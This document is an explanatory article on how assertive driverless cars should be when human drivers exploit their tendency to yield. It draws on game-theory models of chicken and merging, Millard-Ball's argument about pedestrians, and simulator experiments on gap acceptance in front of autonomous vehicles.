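# How Assertive Autonomous Vehicles Should Be When Human Drivers Exploit Their Caution

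## What it means for a driverless car to be assertive

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, at least within a set area or under set conditions. Its assertiveness is how readily it takes or keeps a place on the road that someone else wants at the same moment, while staying able to avoid a crash. The opposite, deference, means giving way to another road user, including when the AV has the right to go first. The engineers who write the software decide how assertive or deferential the AV is, and human drivers who learn how it behaves can take advantage of it.

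A four-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign and drivers take turns, is the simplest example. Suppose an AV and a human driver arrive together, with the AV on the right, so it is the AV's turn. The human driver knows from experience that these cars always wait, so he lets his car roll forward half a metre. The AV's software detects that his car might be about to pull out and keeps the brake on, and he drives through. If each driver behind him does the same, the AV may be stuck there for as long as the queue lasts.

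Something like this happened to a Google test car in 2009. Richtel and Dougherty (2015), in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, a New York Times report, described a car that could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward. The article, which also ran as The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, has had a long afterlife in research. Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, trace to it the assumption, in an early model of pedestrians and driverless cars, that AVs will be more cautious and law-abiding than people. (The model treats the meeting as a game of chicken, in which each player gains by going first and both lose most if neither yields.)

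The story is weak evidence that people exploit AVs. Richtel and Dougherty do not report that the other drivers knew what kind of car they were facing. Rolling forward is also an ordinary signal. Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook* instructs drivers at a four-way stop to roll slowly forward, once they have stopped and let pedestrians cross, to show that they mean to go. The problem was also outdated by the time the newspaper printed the story. A Google spokeswoman told the reporters that the cars now inched forward at four-way stops themselves, and an engineer on the project had described the same behaviour nine months earlier. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since made further changes to how its cars drive.

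### Vehicles, priority and gaps

An AV monitors the road and does all of the driving itself, at least in specific driving modes. Many new cars steer and brake for themselves on a motorway but need a person to watch, so they are not AVs. TRL's *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), a British simulator study, counts only levels 4 and 5 of the engineering society SAE's scale as AVs. Level 4 systems drive themselves in specific modes, and level 5 systems do so under all conditions. The first global rules for such systems, adopted in June 2026 according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), use much the same idea. Manufacturers must show that the system can perform the complete driving task, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* says includes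 steering, accelerating, slowing, lighting and signalling.

A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Waymo's robotaxis had reached 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November, California regulators banned them from the state's freeways and Waymo suspended driving on interstates nationwide. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the fleet is therefore back to running mainly on local roads, where the four-way stops are.

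Right of way is the legal priority to go first. Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, the vehicle that reaches an intersection first has it, so an AV that stops one second before another car may leave before it. If the two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. California's *Vehicle Code section 21800* applies the same rule to two vehicles that enter an intersection at the same time. The DMV also advises drivers never to assume that others will give them the right of way, and to give it up when doing so will help prevent a collision, so some deference is part of good driving.

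Where one stream of traffic has priority, other drivers have to find a space in it. Gap acceptance is the decision to enter a space between two vehicles, and a driver's critical gap is the smallest one they will accept. In a TRL study, participants waited at a give-way line while 20 simulated vehicles passed at a constant 20 mph, with gaps that grew from 0.5 seconds to 6.5 seconds (about 4.5 to 58 metres). A driver who lets a 4-second gap pass and enters one of 4.5 seconds has a critical gap between the two.

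Researchers often measure gaps between vehicles in seconds because distance is misleading without speed. A gap of 10 metres lasts about 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 20 km/h. Time headway is the number of seconds between one vehicle passing a point and the next one passing it. Measured from the rear bumper of the leading car to the front bumper of the one behind, the headway in the 50 km/h example is about 0.7 seconds. Some researchers measure from front bumper to front bumper, which adds the length of the leading car. If that car is 4.5 metres long, the headway in the same example is just over one second.

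A cut-in is a lane change that ends directly in front of another vehicle. Its danger depends less on the gap than on how fast the gap is closing. This is measured by time to collision, the number of seconds until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed, which has a value only while they are getting closer. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reconstructs a cut-in from Waymo's recordings in which the time to collision changed quickly. The human driver began the move 12 metres ahead of the AV and was going faster, so there was no time to collision. As the car crossed into the AV's lane, it was 7.6 metres ahead and braking, and the AV was gaining on it by 3.0 metres per second, so the time to collision was 2.5 seconds (7.6 ÷ 3.0). By the end of the merge, the gap was 5.0 metres, the closing speed 4.4 metres per second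 and the time to collision 1.1 seconds. The AV then slowed, and three seconds later the gap had barely grown, to 5.5 metres, but the danger had passed because the two cars were travelling at nearly the same speed.

### Assertive, aggressive and illegal driving

Google's Nathaniel Fairfield told Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, "We found that we actually need to be - not aggressive - but assertive." Fairfield said that on freeways the cars followed the vehicle ahead more closely than some driver-training manuals recommend, to discourage others from darting into the space, and that at a four-way stop they inched forward decisively when their turn came. Donald Norman, a design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, seems to have meant much the same thing when he told Richtel and Dougherty that the cars had to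 learn to be "aggressive in the right amount".

Assertive driving is still confused with aggressive driving. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark that sorts driving by style, classes a car that may meet merging traffic as aggressive if its average speed and peak acceleration are both high, because it "maintains assertive forward motion". Participants in a driving study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), judged vehicles similarly by how they moved. One called the AVs "aggressive, reckless", and others found certain vehicles more assertive, aggressive or hard to read, even when they did not link this to a type of vehicle. Such impressions matter to the people who have them, but they make a poor definition because a brisk merge that nobody had to brake for can get the same label as one that put other drivers in danger.

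A better test is what the manoeuvre makes other people do. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, an international treaty, prohibits a driver who must give way from carrying on if this might compel other drivers to change speed or direction "abruptly". The word "abruptly" matters because traffic would stop if drivers could never cause others to slow down. British officials made the same point in April 2026 when they proposed guidance on the draft UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), joining from an on-ramp or waiting to turn across traffic may oblige others to adapt their speed and still count as normal interaction.

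Assertive driving means taking a place on the road that one is allowed to take, while requiring at most a mild adjustment from anyone else. Aggressive driving forces others to brake hard or swerve. Suppose a car cuts in 10 metres ahead of another doing 50 km/h, whose driver takes half a second to react. If the first car is doing 40 km/h, the driver behind needs to slow at only about 0.45 metres per second squared to avoid hitting it, and can usually do so by lifting off the accelerator. If the first car is doing 20 km/h, the same 10-metre gap requires slowing at about 6 metres per second squared, which is effectively an emergency stop.

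Whether a manoeuvre is legal is a separate question from whether it is aggressive. A legal manoeuvre can be aggressive, as when a driver whose turn it is at a four-way stop sees another car creeping towards the junction and accelerates hard in front of it, forcing the other driver to brake sharply. The first driver had priority and may have been within the speed limit, although a court might still find the driving careless. A common example of a harmless but illegal manoeuvre is crossing a double yellow line, where the law forbids it, to leave room for a cyclist or a road crew while the oncoming lane is empty. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) reported a proposal to teach AVs when such exceptions were acceptable, and quoted a researcher named Schoettle, whose concern was "how much do you let them break the law?"

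A recent incident shows why the definition of assertiveness includes the words "that one may take". On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line when the officers closed the gap. The car was not being assertive, because the place it was trying for was not open to anyone. "Aggressive" is also the wrong word, because nothing in the account suggests that the car made another driver brake hard.

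### Exploitation and what resembles it

Exploitation here means that people take a place or priority from an AV that they would not take from a human driver, because they expect the AV to yield. TRL's report cites British research from 2014 and 2016 in which members of the public predicted that pranksters would keep jumping out in front of AVs, and imagined that drivers could "bully" the vehicles.

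Bill Windsor, a safety expert at the insurer Nationwide, told Richtel and Dougherty about a trip in a Volvo whose cruise control kept the recommended distance from the car ahead. Drivers in the next lane often tried to squeeze into the gap, presumably with no idea that software was setting it. A long gap attracts cut-ins whoever is driving, so cut-ins in front of AVs need to be compared with those in front of human-driven cars before they count as evidence of how people treat AVs.

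Even a real difference may have an innocent cause. A driver who usually wants 5 seconds to pull out of a side road might pull out when an AV is 4 seconds away. She may have misjudged the distance, and would have made the same mistake in front of a delivery van. Or she may believe, correctly, that the AV has seen her and will brake promptly, so that 4 seconds in front of it are as safe as 5 in front of a person who might be looking at a phone. Alhuraish and colleagues call the second possibility implicit recalibration. They distinguish it from purposeful exploitation, in which the driver goes because she knows the AV will not compete with her for the gap.

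One way to tell trust in an AV's brakes from exploitation is to imagine replacing the AV with a human driver who is just as attentive but might refuse to yield. A driver who was relying on the AV's brakes and attention would still go, while one who was relying on its deference would wait. Nobody can apply this test to a recorded gap, because the gap looks the same in both cases and a driver may be relying on both at once. Sound trust can also turn into misjudgement. Trende and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how fast an AV will react, with dangerous results.

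A driverless car can lose its turn even when nobody is trying to take it. In a 2015 story carried by The Robot Report, a cyclist described meeting a Google car that had reached a stop line a fraction of a second before him. He waited for it to go, balancing on his pedals. The car inched forward, he rocked the handlebars to stay upright, and the car stopped again. An observer counting lost turns would have recorded this as a win for the cyclist, even though he only wanted the car to go.

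### What too much and too little caution cost

An AV that gives way too readily delays its passengers and the people behind it, but giving way too little puts other people at risk, most of whom never chose to share the road with it. The negotiators of the UN rules dealt with both problems, according to summaries published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Paragraph 6.1.2.1 of the draft concerned crashes that the system causes, and paragraph 6.1.2.3 concerned unreasonable disruption of traffic.

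A slow AV can cause ordinary traffic delays. Automotive Fleet's *Google's Autonomous Vehicle Gets Pulled Over* (2015) reported that a police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google car in November 2015 for driving 24 mph in a 35 mph zone as traffic built up around it. Each mile at that speed takes 47 seconds longer than at the limit, both for the AV and for any drivers stuck behind it.

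Caution may also make driving less safe. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in 2015 that the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be", and Fortune (2015) reported that human drivers had rear-ended the cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars drove too cautiously. That link is uncertain. In a rear-end crash that August, the Google employee on board had braked manually for a pedestrian, and the company's report suggested that the software, if left in control, might have braked less hard and given the car behind more room.

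The standard early example of the harm assertiveness can cause is a Google car's collision with a bus on 14 February 2016. Google's engineers had taught the car to hug the kerb when waiting to turn right from a wide lane, so that vehicles behind it could pass on the left. According to Waymo (2016), the car was doing this when it found sandbags around a storm drain in its path. It stopped, let some vehicles pass, and hit the bus as it began angling back towards the centre of the lane. The speeds were very low and nobody was hurt. Physics Today (2016) reported that the person on board had not taken control because they believed the bus would yield.

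## Why a car that always yields loses the contest for the gap

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses, treats a meeting like the one between the Google car and the bus as a game of chicken. Suppose a human driver and an AV are both trying to enter the same gap. A side that gives way loses T = 4 seconds, and in a crash each side loses C = 10,000 seconds. That is nearly three hours, roughly the time a driver spends on calls to the insurer and trips to the garage over a dented door. For the AV, the seconds stand for its passengers' time and its operator's trouble. If both give way, both lose 4 seconds before one of them moves.

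| | AV gives way | AV holds its place |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver gives way** | Driver −4, AV −4 | Driver −4, AV 0 |
| **Driver goes first** | Driver 0, AV −4 | Driver −10,000, AV −10,000 |

If the AV gives way, the driver should go, because she loses nothing instead of 4 seconds. If it holds its place, she should wait, because losing 4 seconds is better than losing 10,000. The same reasoning applies to the AV. This leaves two Nash equilibria, driver first or AV first, which are outcomes where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The numbers alone don't determine which one occurs, so the result depends on right of way, custom and what each side expects of the other.

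Suppose the driver thinks the AV will hold its place with probability p. If she waits, she loses T whatever the AV does. If she goes, she loses C with probability p and otherwise nothing, so her average loss is pC. She therefore gains by going when p is less than T/C, which here is 4/10,000, or 1 in 2,500. This threshold rises with the length of the wait, to 1 in 167 if she would lose a minute by waiting. It falls with the severity of the crash, to 1 in 2.5 million for a crash as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or almost four months.

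No human driver is certain to yield. Some are looking at a phone, some are drunk, and some would risk a collision to go first. If the driver in the example puts the chance that a human won't yield, p, at 1 in 1,000, she loses 10 seconds on average by going first and 4 by waiting, so she waits. If an AV is certain to yield, p is zero and she loses nothing by going, so going is always better. Alhuraish and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other side does. Going is not dominant in the full table, because it is disastrous if the AV holds its place (the right-hand column), but it becomes the only sensible choice once the driver can rule that out.

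The AV's deference changes a driver's decision only if her T/C lies between the chance that the AV will hold its place and the chance that a human would. A driver who faces a one-minute wait, with a threshold of 1 in 167, would pull out in front of either an AV or a human, so she is not exploiting the AV's caution.

### Commitment and reputation

One way to win at chicken is to make yourself unable to yield and let the other player see it. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that players gain by behaving like a sociopath who would rather die than lose. Ordinary drivers do a milder version of this when they nose into a junction while staring straight ahead, because they seem not to have noticed anyone and their car is already in the way.

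Moving first works because it leaves the other road user to choose between stopping and crashing. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) summarises an analysis by Bjørnskau of cyclists at zebra crossings in Norway. In that analysis, the cyclist moves first, and the only stable outcome is that the cyclist rides across and the driver yields, even though cyclists generally have to dismount to have priority there.

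An AV that always yields is programmed to brake whenever that would prevent a crash. If other drivers know this, the AV can't use the risk of a crash to make them give way. A careless driver gets the gap because nobody can count on him to stop.

A company cannot easily fix this by announcing that its cars will hold their place, because other drivers have to believe that the car might not yield. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, points out that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, and infers that the cars will have to avoid all contact with pedestrians and cyclists. A company that pays for every collision would probably be bluffing if it said its cars would not yield.

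An AV can still get a gap without bluffing. If it starts promptly when its turn comes, it may be in the junction before anyone else has moved forward, and other drivers will then stop to avoid hitting it. Always yielding puts it at the greatest disadvantage when it and another vehicle arrive at almost the same time.

People can also learn a fleet's habits faster than they learn those of human drivers. Someone who sees a delivery van give way learns only about that driver. AVs that run the same software behave alike, so each encounter with one is evidence about all of them, and people can share what they have seen. The Register (2016), reporting on Millard-Ball's work, wrote that pedestrians either know AVs will defer to them or will find out by encountering them, and Scientific American expected pedestrians to work this out quickly.

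Drivers would need a long time to learn from experience alone how rarely an AV holds its place. To be 95% sure that it does so in fewer than 1 in 2,500 meetings, an observer would have to watch it yield about 7,500 times in a row. No commuter has that much experience of AVs, although a whole city might. People who exploit AVs are therefore probably relying on reputation, on what they have heard about the programming, or on a handful of meetings. Their beliefs may also be out of date, because a software update can change how the entire fleet behaves overnight.

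### Millard-Ball's argument

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied game theory to people on foot. The author, then a planning researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had published the article online in 2016. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A pedestrian who wants to cross weighs the time saved against the risk that a car will not stop.
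2. On most streets today pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose than drivers do and some drivers are drunk or inattentive.
3. An AV is never drunk or distracted, it obeys the law, and it slows down for anyone unpredictable.
4. Pedestrians know this.
5. The AV can see far enough ahead, and is going slowly enough, to stop in time.

If all five hold, pedestrians can cross in front of AVs whenever they like. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model yielded to a human driver but crossed when the car was self-driving.

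Millard-Ball imagines a 2050 in which AVs are the norm. Traffic in Manhattan and San Francisco is gridlocked, people cross wherever they want, and children play basketball in residential streets. Cyclists ride in the middle of the lane because the cars behind them will wait. Driving across a dense city becomes so slow that people walk or cycle instead. UC Santa Cruz's campus news adds that the strategic disadvantage of always yielding may discourage people from adopting AVs. Millard-Ball also expects AVs to cut in on each other, since an owner who wants to get home gains nothing from a car that cooperates with other cars.

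The theory carries over to human drivers fairly directly. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) uses one model for an AV meeting either another vehicle at an unsigned intersection or a pedestrian crossing the road. But a pedestrian who is hit may spend months recovering or die, so almost any doubt about whether a human driver will yield is enough to make them wait, and an AV that removes this doubt changes their behavior a lot. A driver at a low-speed junction mostly risks damage to the car, and will take more chances whether the other car is an AV or has a human driver. Millard-Ball's conclusion should therefore be somewhat weaker for drivers than for pedestrians.

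### Do the premises hold?

To exploit an AV's caution, people have to know which cars are AVs. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball's paper treats whether they can tell as an open question while AVs and human-driven cars share the road. Suppose again that a human driver holds his place 1 time in 1,000 and an AV never does. If AVs look like any other car, the chance that an unknown car will hold its place falls below the threshold of 1 in 2,500 only when AVs make up more than 60% of traffic. If people can recognise AVs, they can exploit even the first one in town. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) cites field experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers following an AV behaved differently only when they could see that it was one.

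The premise that AVs yield unconditionally was already doubtful when Millard-Ball published it. Google's cars were by then inching forward at four-way stops, so a driver could no longer win just by looking as if he might go. He could still win by driving into the junction, because the car would brake for him, but that committed him to much more than rolling forward half a metre.

Shame also restrains drivers. A driver who pushes in may get honked at or glared at, and if avoiding that is worth losing 4 seconds to her, she will wait even when p is zero. An AV has no driver to offend, which probably weakens this restraint but doesn't remove it, because the AV may have passengers and other drivers may be queuing behind it.

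Some people do not trust an AV to stop. With a threshold of 1 in 2,500, a driver who even slightly suspects that the sensors will miss her will wait, and someone who trusts software less than people will give an AV more room than she gives a human driver. Even when people trust an AV, it cannot always stop in time. At 50 km/h, an AV that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop, so it will hit a person who steps out 15 metres ahead unless it can swerve. This is why Millard-Ball includes the proviso about sight distances and speeds.

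Finally, the police might intervene. Millard-Ball lists stricter enforcement against jaywalking, along with fences between pavement and road, among the ways cities could respond. Michieli and Badia tested a fine in a game between a cyclist and a vehicle at a zebra crossing. Without the fine, the AV always does best to stop, so a cyclist who recognises the AV rides across. In front of a human driver, the cyclist gives way 94% of the time. If crossing always brings a fine of 15 points, the cyclist waits and the AV goes.

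That result depends on a new social norm as well as the fine. In Michieli and Badia's original numbers, a cyclist gets 20 points for riding across in front of a stopped AV and 3 for waiting beside one. A fine of 15 cuts the first payoff to 5, which still beats 3. Waiting becomes the better choice because they also raise its value to 15, on the ground that it is now the correct behaviour.

If a driver has probability e of paying a fine worth F seconds of her time, going carries an expected penalty of eF seconds. For someone who values her time at $20 an hour, a $200 fine is worth 36,000 seconds, so any chance of paying it above 1 in 9,000 outweighs a saving of 4 seconds. By this calculation, almost any policing would deter drivers from taking an AV's turn at a stop sign. But people casually roll through stop signs to save a second or two, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation. Fines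 would also do little about merging, because moving into a space that an AV has opened is usually legal.

### Merging as a game

Researchers were using game theory to study contests between drivers well before robotaxis existed. A driver joining a motorway has a short acceleration lane in which to find a gap. Many early studies assumed that the joining driver picked a gap among cars that did not react. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, objected that drivers on the motorway often give way by changing lanes, so each driver affects the other.

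In Kita's game, the joining driver either merges or stays in the acceleration lane, and the driver on the motorway either gives way or carries on. Each predicts what the other will do and picks the best reply. The game is non-zero-sum, so one driver's gain need not be the other's loss, because both benefit from a smooth merge and both lose in a crash. In a Japanese project report, *ドライバー相互間の競合・協調行動に着目したミクロ交通解析*, Kita, Tanimoto and Fukuyama (1998) tied both drivers' choices to their driving conditions, above all the time to collision, and checked the model against existing traffic observations.

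In Kita's game, a driver joining the motorway can easily predict what an AV that always gives way will do. His best reply is to merge now, even into gaps he would leave alone if the car behind might carry on. This is the same result as in the table, although the AV may lose little if it can change lanes.

In *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, Kang and Rakha (2020) object that Kita's model assumes drivers have perfect information, which real drivers don't have, and that vehicles keep a constant speed while merging. In their own model, the joining driver can merge, wait for the other car to pass or overtake it, and the other driver can yield or block. The drivers play repeatedly as the cars approach, and their earlier decisions influence later ones, so a driver does not change her mind with every small change in the gap. The model correctly predicted about 86% of choices in recordings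 from a real on-ramp. That result is less impressive if most drivers made the same choice, which is possible because Kang and Rakha say that drivers rarely compete for a merge.

*Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation* (Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2021) compares three game-theory models of merging, including Kang and Rakha's, with an older rule under which the joining car waits for a safe gap and no other driver helps it. The models were run on a simulated motorway with a 40-metre acceleration lane. In heavy traffic, cars spent 17 seconds in that lane under the older rule, against 7.5 to 10 seconds under the game-theory models. The road carried about 7,300 vehicles an hour under the older rule and between 8,700 and 10,100 under the game-theory models. However, all three game-theory models caused some crashes, while the older rule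 caused none.

### Two people and one merge point

Traffic recordings show where cars went but not when drivers pressed the pedals, and researchers cannot choose how each encounter starts. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, avoided both problems by having two people drive in the same simulation. Nine pairs took part at Delft University of Technology, with partners at separate screens in the same room, unable to see or hear each other. Each person had a view from above of two lanes that joined after 100 metres, and controlled one car with a gas and a brake pedal. They could not steer, and neither car had right of way.

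For the first 50 metres both cars were in a tunnel, where the participants could watch them but not control them. The cars travelled at about 10 metres per second and would always collide if neither driver reacted. Siebinga and colleagues varied which car was on course to be ahead at the merge point and by how much (0, 2 or 4 metres), and whether one car was 0.8 metres per second faster. This gave 11 conditions, and each pair drove each condition 10 times, for 990 trials. The researchers told participants to keep to the initial speed and avoid a crash. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver changed speed, and a crash froze the simulation for 20 seconds, which was longer than a trial.

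The starting positions mostly decided who merged first. Ten of the 11 conditions gave one car an advantage. In five of those, the same car won every trial that did not end in a crash, whoever was driving, and in a sixth condition one car won all but one of those trials. The result was close to even only when the cars were exactly level. In the researchers' statistical model, a projected lead of 4 metres multiplied a driver's odds of merging first by about 100. Being 0.8 metres per second faster with no projected lead divided the odds by about 15, because the faster car had come out of the tunnel behind the slower one.

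The participants had probably also worked out who would go first while still in the tunnel, because one usually accelerated and the other braked as soon as they had control. They then held the pedal steady until something prompted a new decision, so their speed rose or fell at a constant rate. A driver continually calculating the best response would have made smooth, continuous corrections. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it no longer is.

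The researchers mention an earlier study of real traffic that labelled drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it. They warn that the positions of the cars, rather than the drivers' character, may explain much of the difference. Likewise, when drivers pass an AV that keeps a long gap, the head start it gives them may explain much of their behavior.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how willing drivers are to risk a crash, because a crash meant a 20-second delay instead of a delay of several hours or a hospital stay. If changing speed felt as bad as losing half a second, the threshold T/C would be 1 in 40, about sixty times higher than in the four-second example. There were 28 crashes in 990 trials, a rate that would be unacceptable on a real road. Each person also faced the same opponent 110 times and may have learned that opponent's habits.

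### Perceived risk in place of rational calculation

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, turned these observations into a model in which nobody solves a game. Each simulated driver has a plan, which is a single constant acceleration for the next 6 seconds. She picks the acceleration a that gives the smallest total of

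(v − v_d)² + a²

added up over those seconds, where v is her speed at each moment and v_d is the speed she wants. In other words, she dislikes both straying from her preferred speed and pressing hard on a pedal. Crashes do not appear in the formula.

The driver watches the other car's position, speed and recent acceleration, with some error in judging the speed, and estimates a range of places where it might be over the next few seconds. Erratic driving widens the range, as does an allowance for surprises such as an emergency stop. Her perceived risk is the chance that the other car will be where her own plan puts her.

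As long as the risk stays below a driver's upper threshold, she keeps her current plan. If it rises above that threshold, she makes a new plan to lower it, and if it then stays below her lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, she returns to her preferred speed. Both thresholds shift with the positions and speeds of the cars, to reflect customs such as the following driver's duty not to hit the car in front. The two drivers communicate only by how they move.

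Siebinga and colleagues estimated upper thresholds ranging from 0.49 to 0.74 for the 18 participants. These are far above 1 in 2,500 because they apply to perceived risk, which is the chance of a collision if the driver sticks to her current plan, judged while she can still change it. The p in the game of chicken is the chance that the other side will not give way at all.

The difference between two drivers' risk thresholds determines which of them acts to avoid a crash. In the third pair, the left driver, whose threshold was 0.49, usually adjusted, while the right driver, whose threshold was 0.63, hardly changed speed. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, the 2023 paper in which the same researchers introduced the framework, had already shown that differences in risk thresholds were enough to produce both cautious and aggressive driving.

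An AV that brakes at the first sign of a conflict behaves like a driver with a very low risk threshold. The other driver sees it slow down, so her perceived risk falls before reaching her own threshold, and she carries on. She takes the gap without knowing that the other car is an AV or thinking about why it braked. By the strict definition, this is not exploitation, because she would have done the same to a timid human driver.

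The model reproduced the experiment well in most respects. Over 990 simulated trials it produced 29 crashes, compared with 28 for the human pairs, and the average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5. The simulated drivers' peak changes in speed were too large by 0.31 metres per second on average. The model was worse at predicting the gap that a particular pair would leave in a particular condition, and it underestimated the effect of a difference in speed. In a few trials both simulated drivers braked and misread each other, and one came to a complete stop, which no human did.

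Siebinga and colleagues set each driver's thresholds using only the change in speed one second after the tunnel, so the model's match on gaps and merging order is not just a result of fitting. However, they tuned some other settings by hand to the same data and have not shown that the model works with steering, indicators or right of way. The model describes how these 18 people behaved well and is a plausible account of merging in general.

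### Predictions that data can check

The two explanations differ on whether it matters that drivers recognize the car as an AV. If drivers exploit AVs because they know the cars will yield, they should treat a marked AV differently from one disguised as an ordinary car, and the difference should grow as a city gets used to the fleet. If drivers are only responding to a car that brakes early, a disguised AV should lose as many gaps as a marked one, starting on its first day.

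The threshold T/C predicts that exploitation should be most common in slow traffic with short delays. It should be rare where a crash would be severe, because even a small doubt about the software is enough to deter people, and where the wait is so long that drivers would push in front of anyone. The merging experiment suggests that driver behaviour should matter mainly when the cars are nearly level, so a fair comparison has to match AVs and human-driven cars on position and speed.

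If expectations matter, people should also treat AVs with different policies differently. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses a simulator experiment in which people met three styles of AV at an intersection, including one that never yielded and one whose decisions came from a neural network trained on encounters between humans. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tests a related model, Sequential Chicken, with pedestrians and a real AV.

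Most drivers may not be playing chicken. Chung and colleagues estimated the payoffs in 7,636 recorded lane changes and found that they rarely matched that game. Drivers who take a gap from an AV may often do so without a contest, because the AV has left more room than they needed.

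## Experiments on whether people take smaller gaps in front of driverless cars

Researchers can make an AV and a human-driven car move identically and vary only what people believe about them. If people then take smaller gaps in front of the AV, their expectations must be the reason, because the AV has not braked early or left extra room. Four studies from Germany, Britain and the Netherlands used this method at junctions. Their results differ, probably because the researchers put drivers under different amounts of pressure, told them different things and measured gaps in different ways.

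### Driving against the clock

Trende and colleagues tested 17 people, with an average age of 26, in a driving simulator. At each intersection, the participant stopped at a stop sign while cars went past at 50 km/h. Only one gap was wide enough to enter, and the participant could either take it or wait until all the traffic had passed. Taking it would force the next car to brake. At half of the intersections, that car was an AV. The researchers had told participants that AVs were programmed to drive defensively to avoid collisions, but all the cars drove alike. Each participant drove through ten intersections without a time limit and ten with one, and could earn extra money by finishing in time.

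| Share of gaps taken | In front of an AV | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| Time limit | 89.0% | 69.4% |

With the time limit, the difference between AVs and human drivers had a p-value of 0.002. If the type of car had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large in about 2 out of 1,000 experiments. Without the limit, people took slightly fewer gaps in front of AVs, a difference of about 6 gaps out of 85, and the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

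The figure of 0.002 is hard to trust because the test treats 168 choices as if 168 people had made them, when 17 people made about ten each. The published averages are compatible with three drivers producing most of the difference by going in front of every AV and no human-driven car. They are also compatible with nearly everyone shifting a little, in which case a test that compared each driver's choices around AVs with the same driver's choices around human-driven cars might give even stronger evidence.

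A time limit increases T, the penalty for waiting in the game of chicken, so it should make people more willing to go in front of any vehicle, as it did here. Without a limit, participants let almost three-quarters of the gaps in front of AVs pass, although they should have gone even to save a few seconds if they were certain that the AVs would yield. Either they doubted that the AV would brake, or saving a few seconds in a simulator did not matter enough to them to make another car brake.

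Each intersection had only one usable gap, so the experiment could not measure anyone's critical gap. An overlapping team, Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022), was able to measure it in a follow-up, *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*. They asked 13 people to make 100 left turns each across oncoming traffic, with gaps from 1 to 6 seconds. One participant felt sick in the simulator, which left 12. This time drivers were always under time pressure, because they earned a €1 bonus for each set of ten intersections they finished within five and a half minutes. About 15% of the cars were AVs, which were yellow and had nobody visible inside. The researchers described the AVs as defensive and quick to brake, but again all the cars drove the same way.

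The critical gap turned out to be the same for both. Drivers took half of the gaps of 3.09 seconds in front of AVs and half of those of 3.08 seconds in front of human drivers. What differed was how consistent they were. Unni and colleagues fitted a curve in which the probability of taking a gap of x seconds is

1 / (1 + e^(−5.89(x − m)/w))

where m is the gap that drivers take half of the time, and w is the range, in seconds, over which the probability climbs from 5% to 95%. That range was 0.65 seconds for AVs and 4.17 seconds for human drivers. The two curves therefore cross at about 3.1 seconds, and the size of the gap determines which kind of car appears to lose more of them:

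| Gap | Taken in front of an AV | Taken in front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | under 1% | 31% |
| 3 seconds | 31% | 47% |
| 3.5 seconds | 98% | 64% |
| 4 seconds | over 99% | 79% |

This might reconcile the two German experiments. Suppose that Trende and colleagues' gap was 3.5 seconds, and that people's critical gap is 3 seconds when they are in a hurry and 4 seconds when they are not. Under the time limit, the gap is larger than the critical gap, so the steeper AV curve predicts more merging in front of AVs. Without the limit, the gap is smaller than the critical gap, so the same curve predicts less. The 2019 results show this pattern. Drivers might have found AVs more predictable without having a smaller critical gap for them.

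The explanation is speculative because Unni and colleagues presented few gaps between 3 and 6 seconds and AVs were rare, so their curve for AVs depends on little data. But the explanation shows why an experiment with a single gap size can make people look bolder in front of AVs when they are only more decisive.

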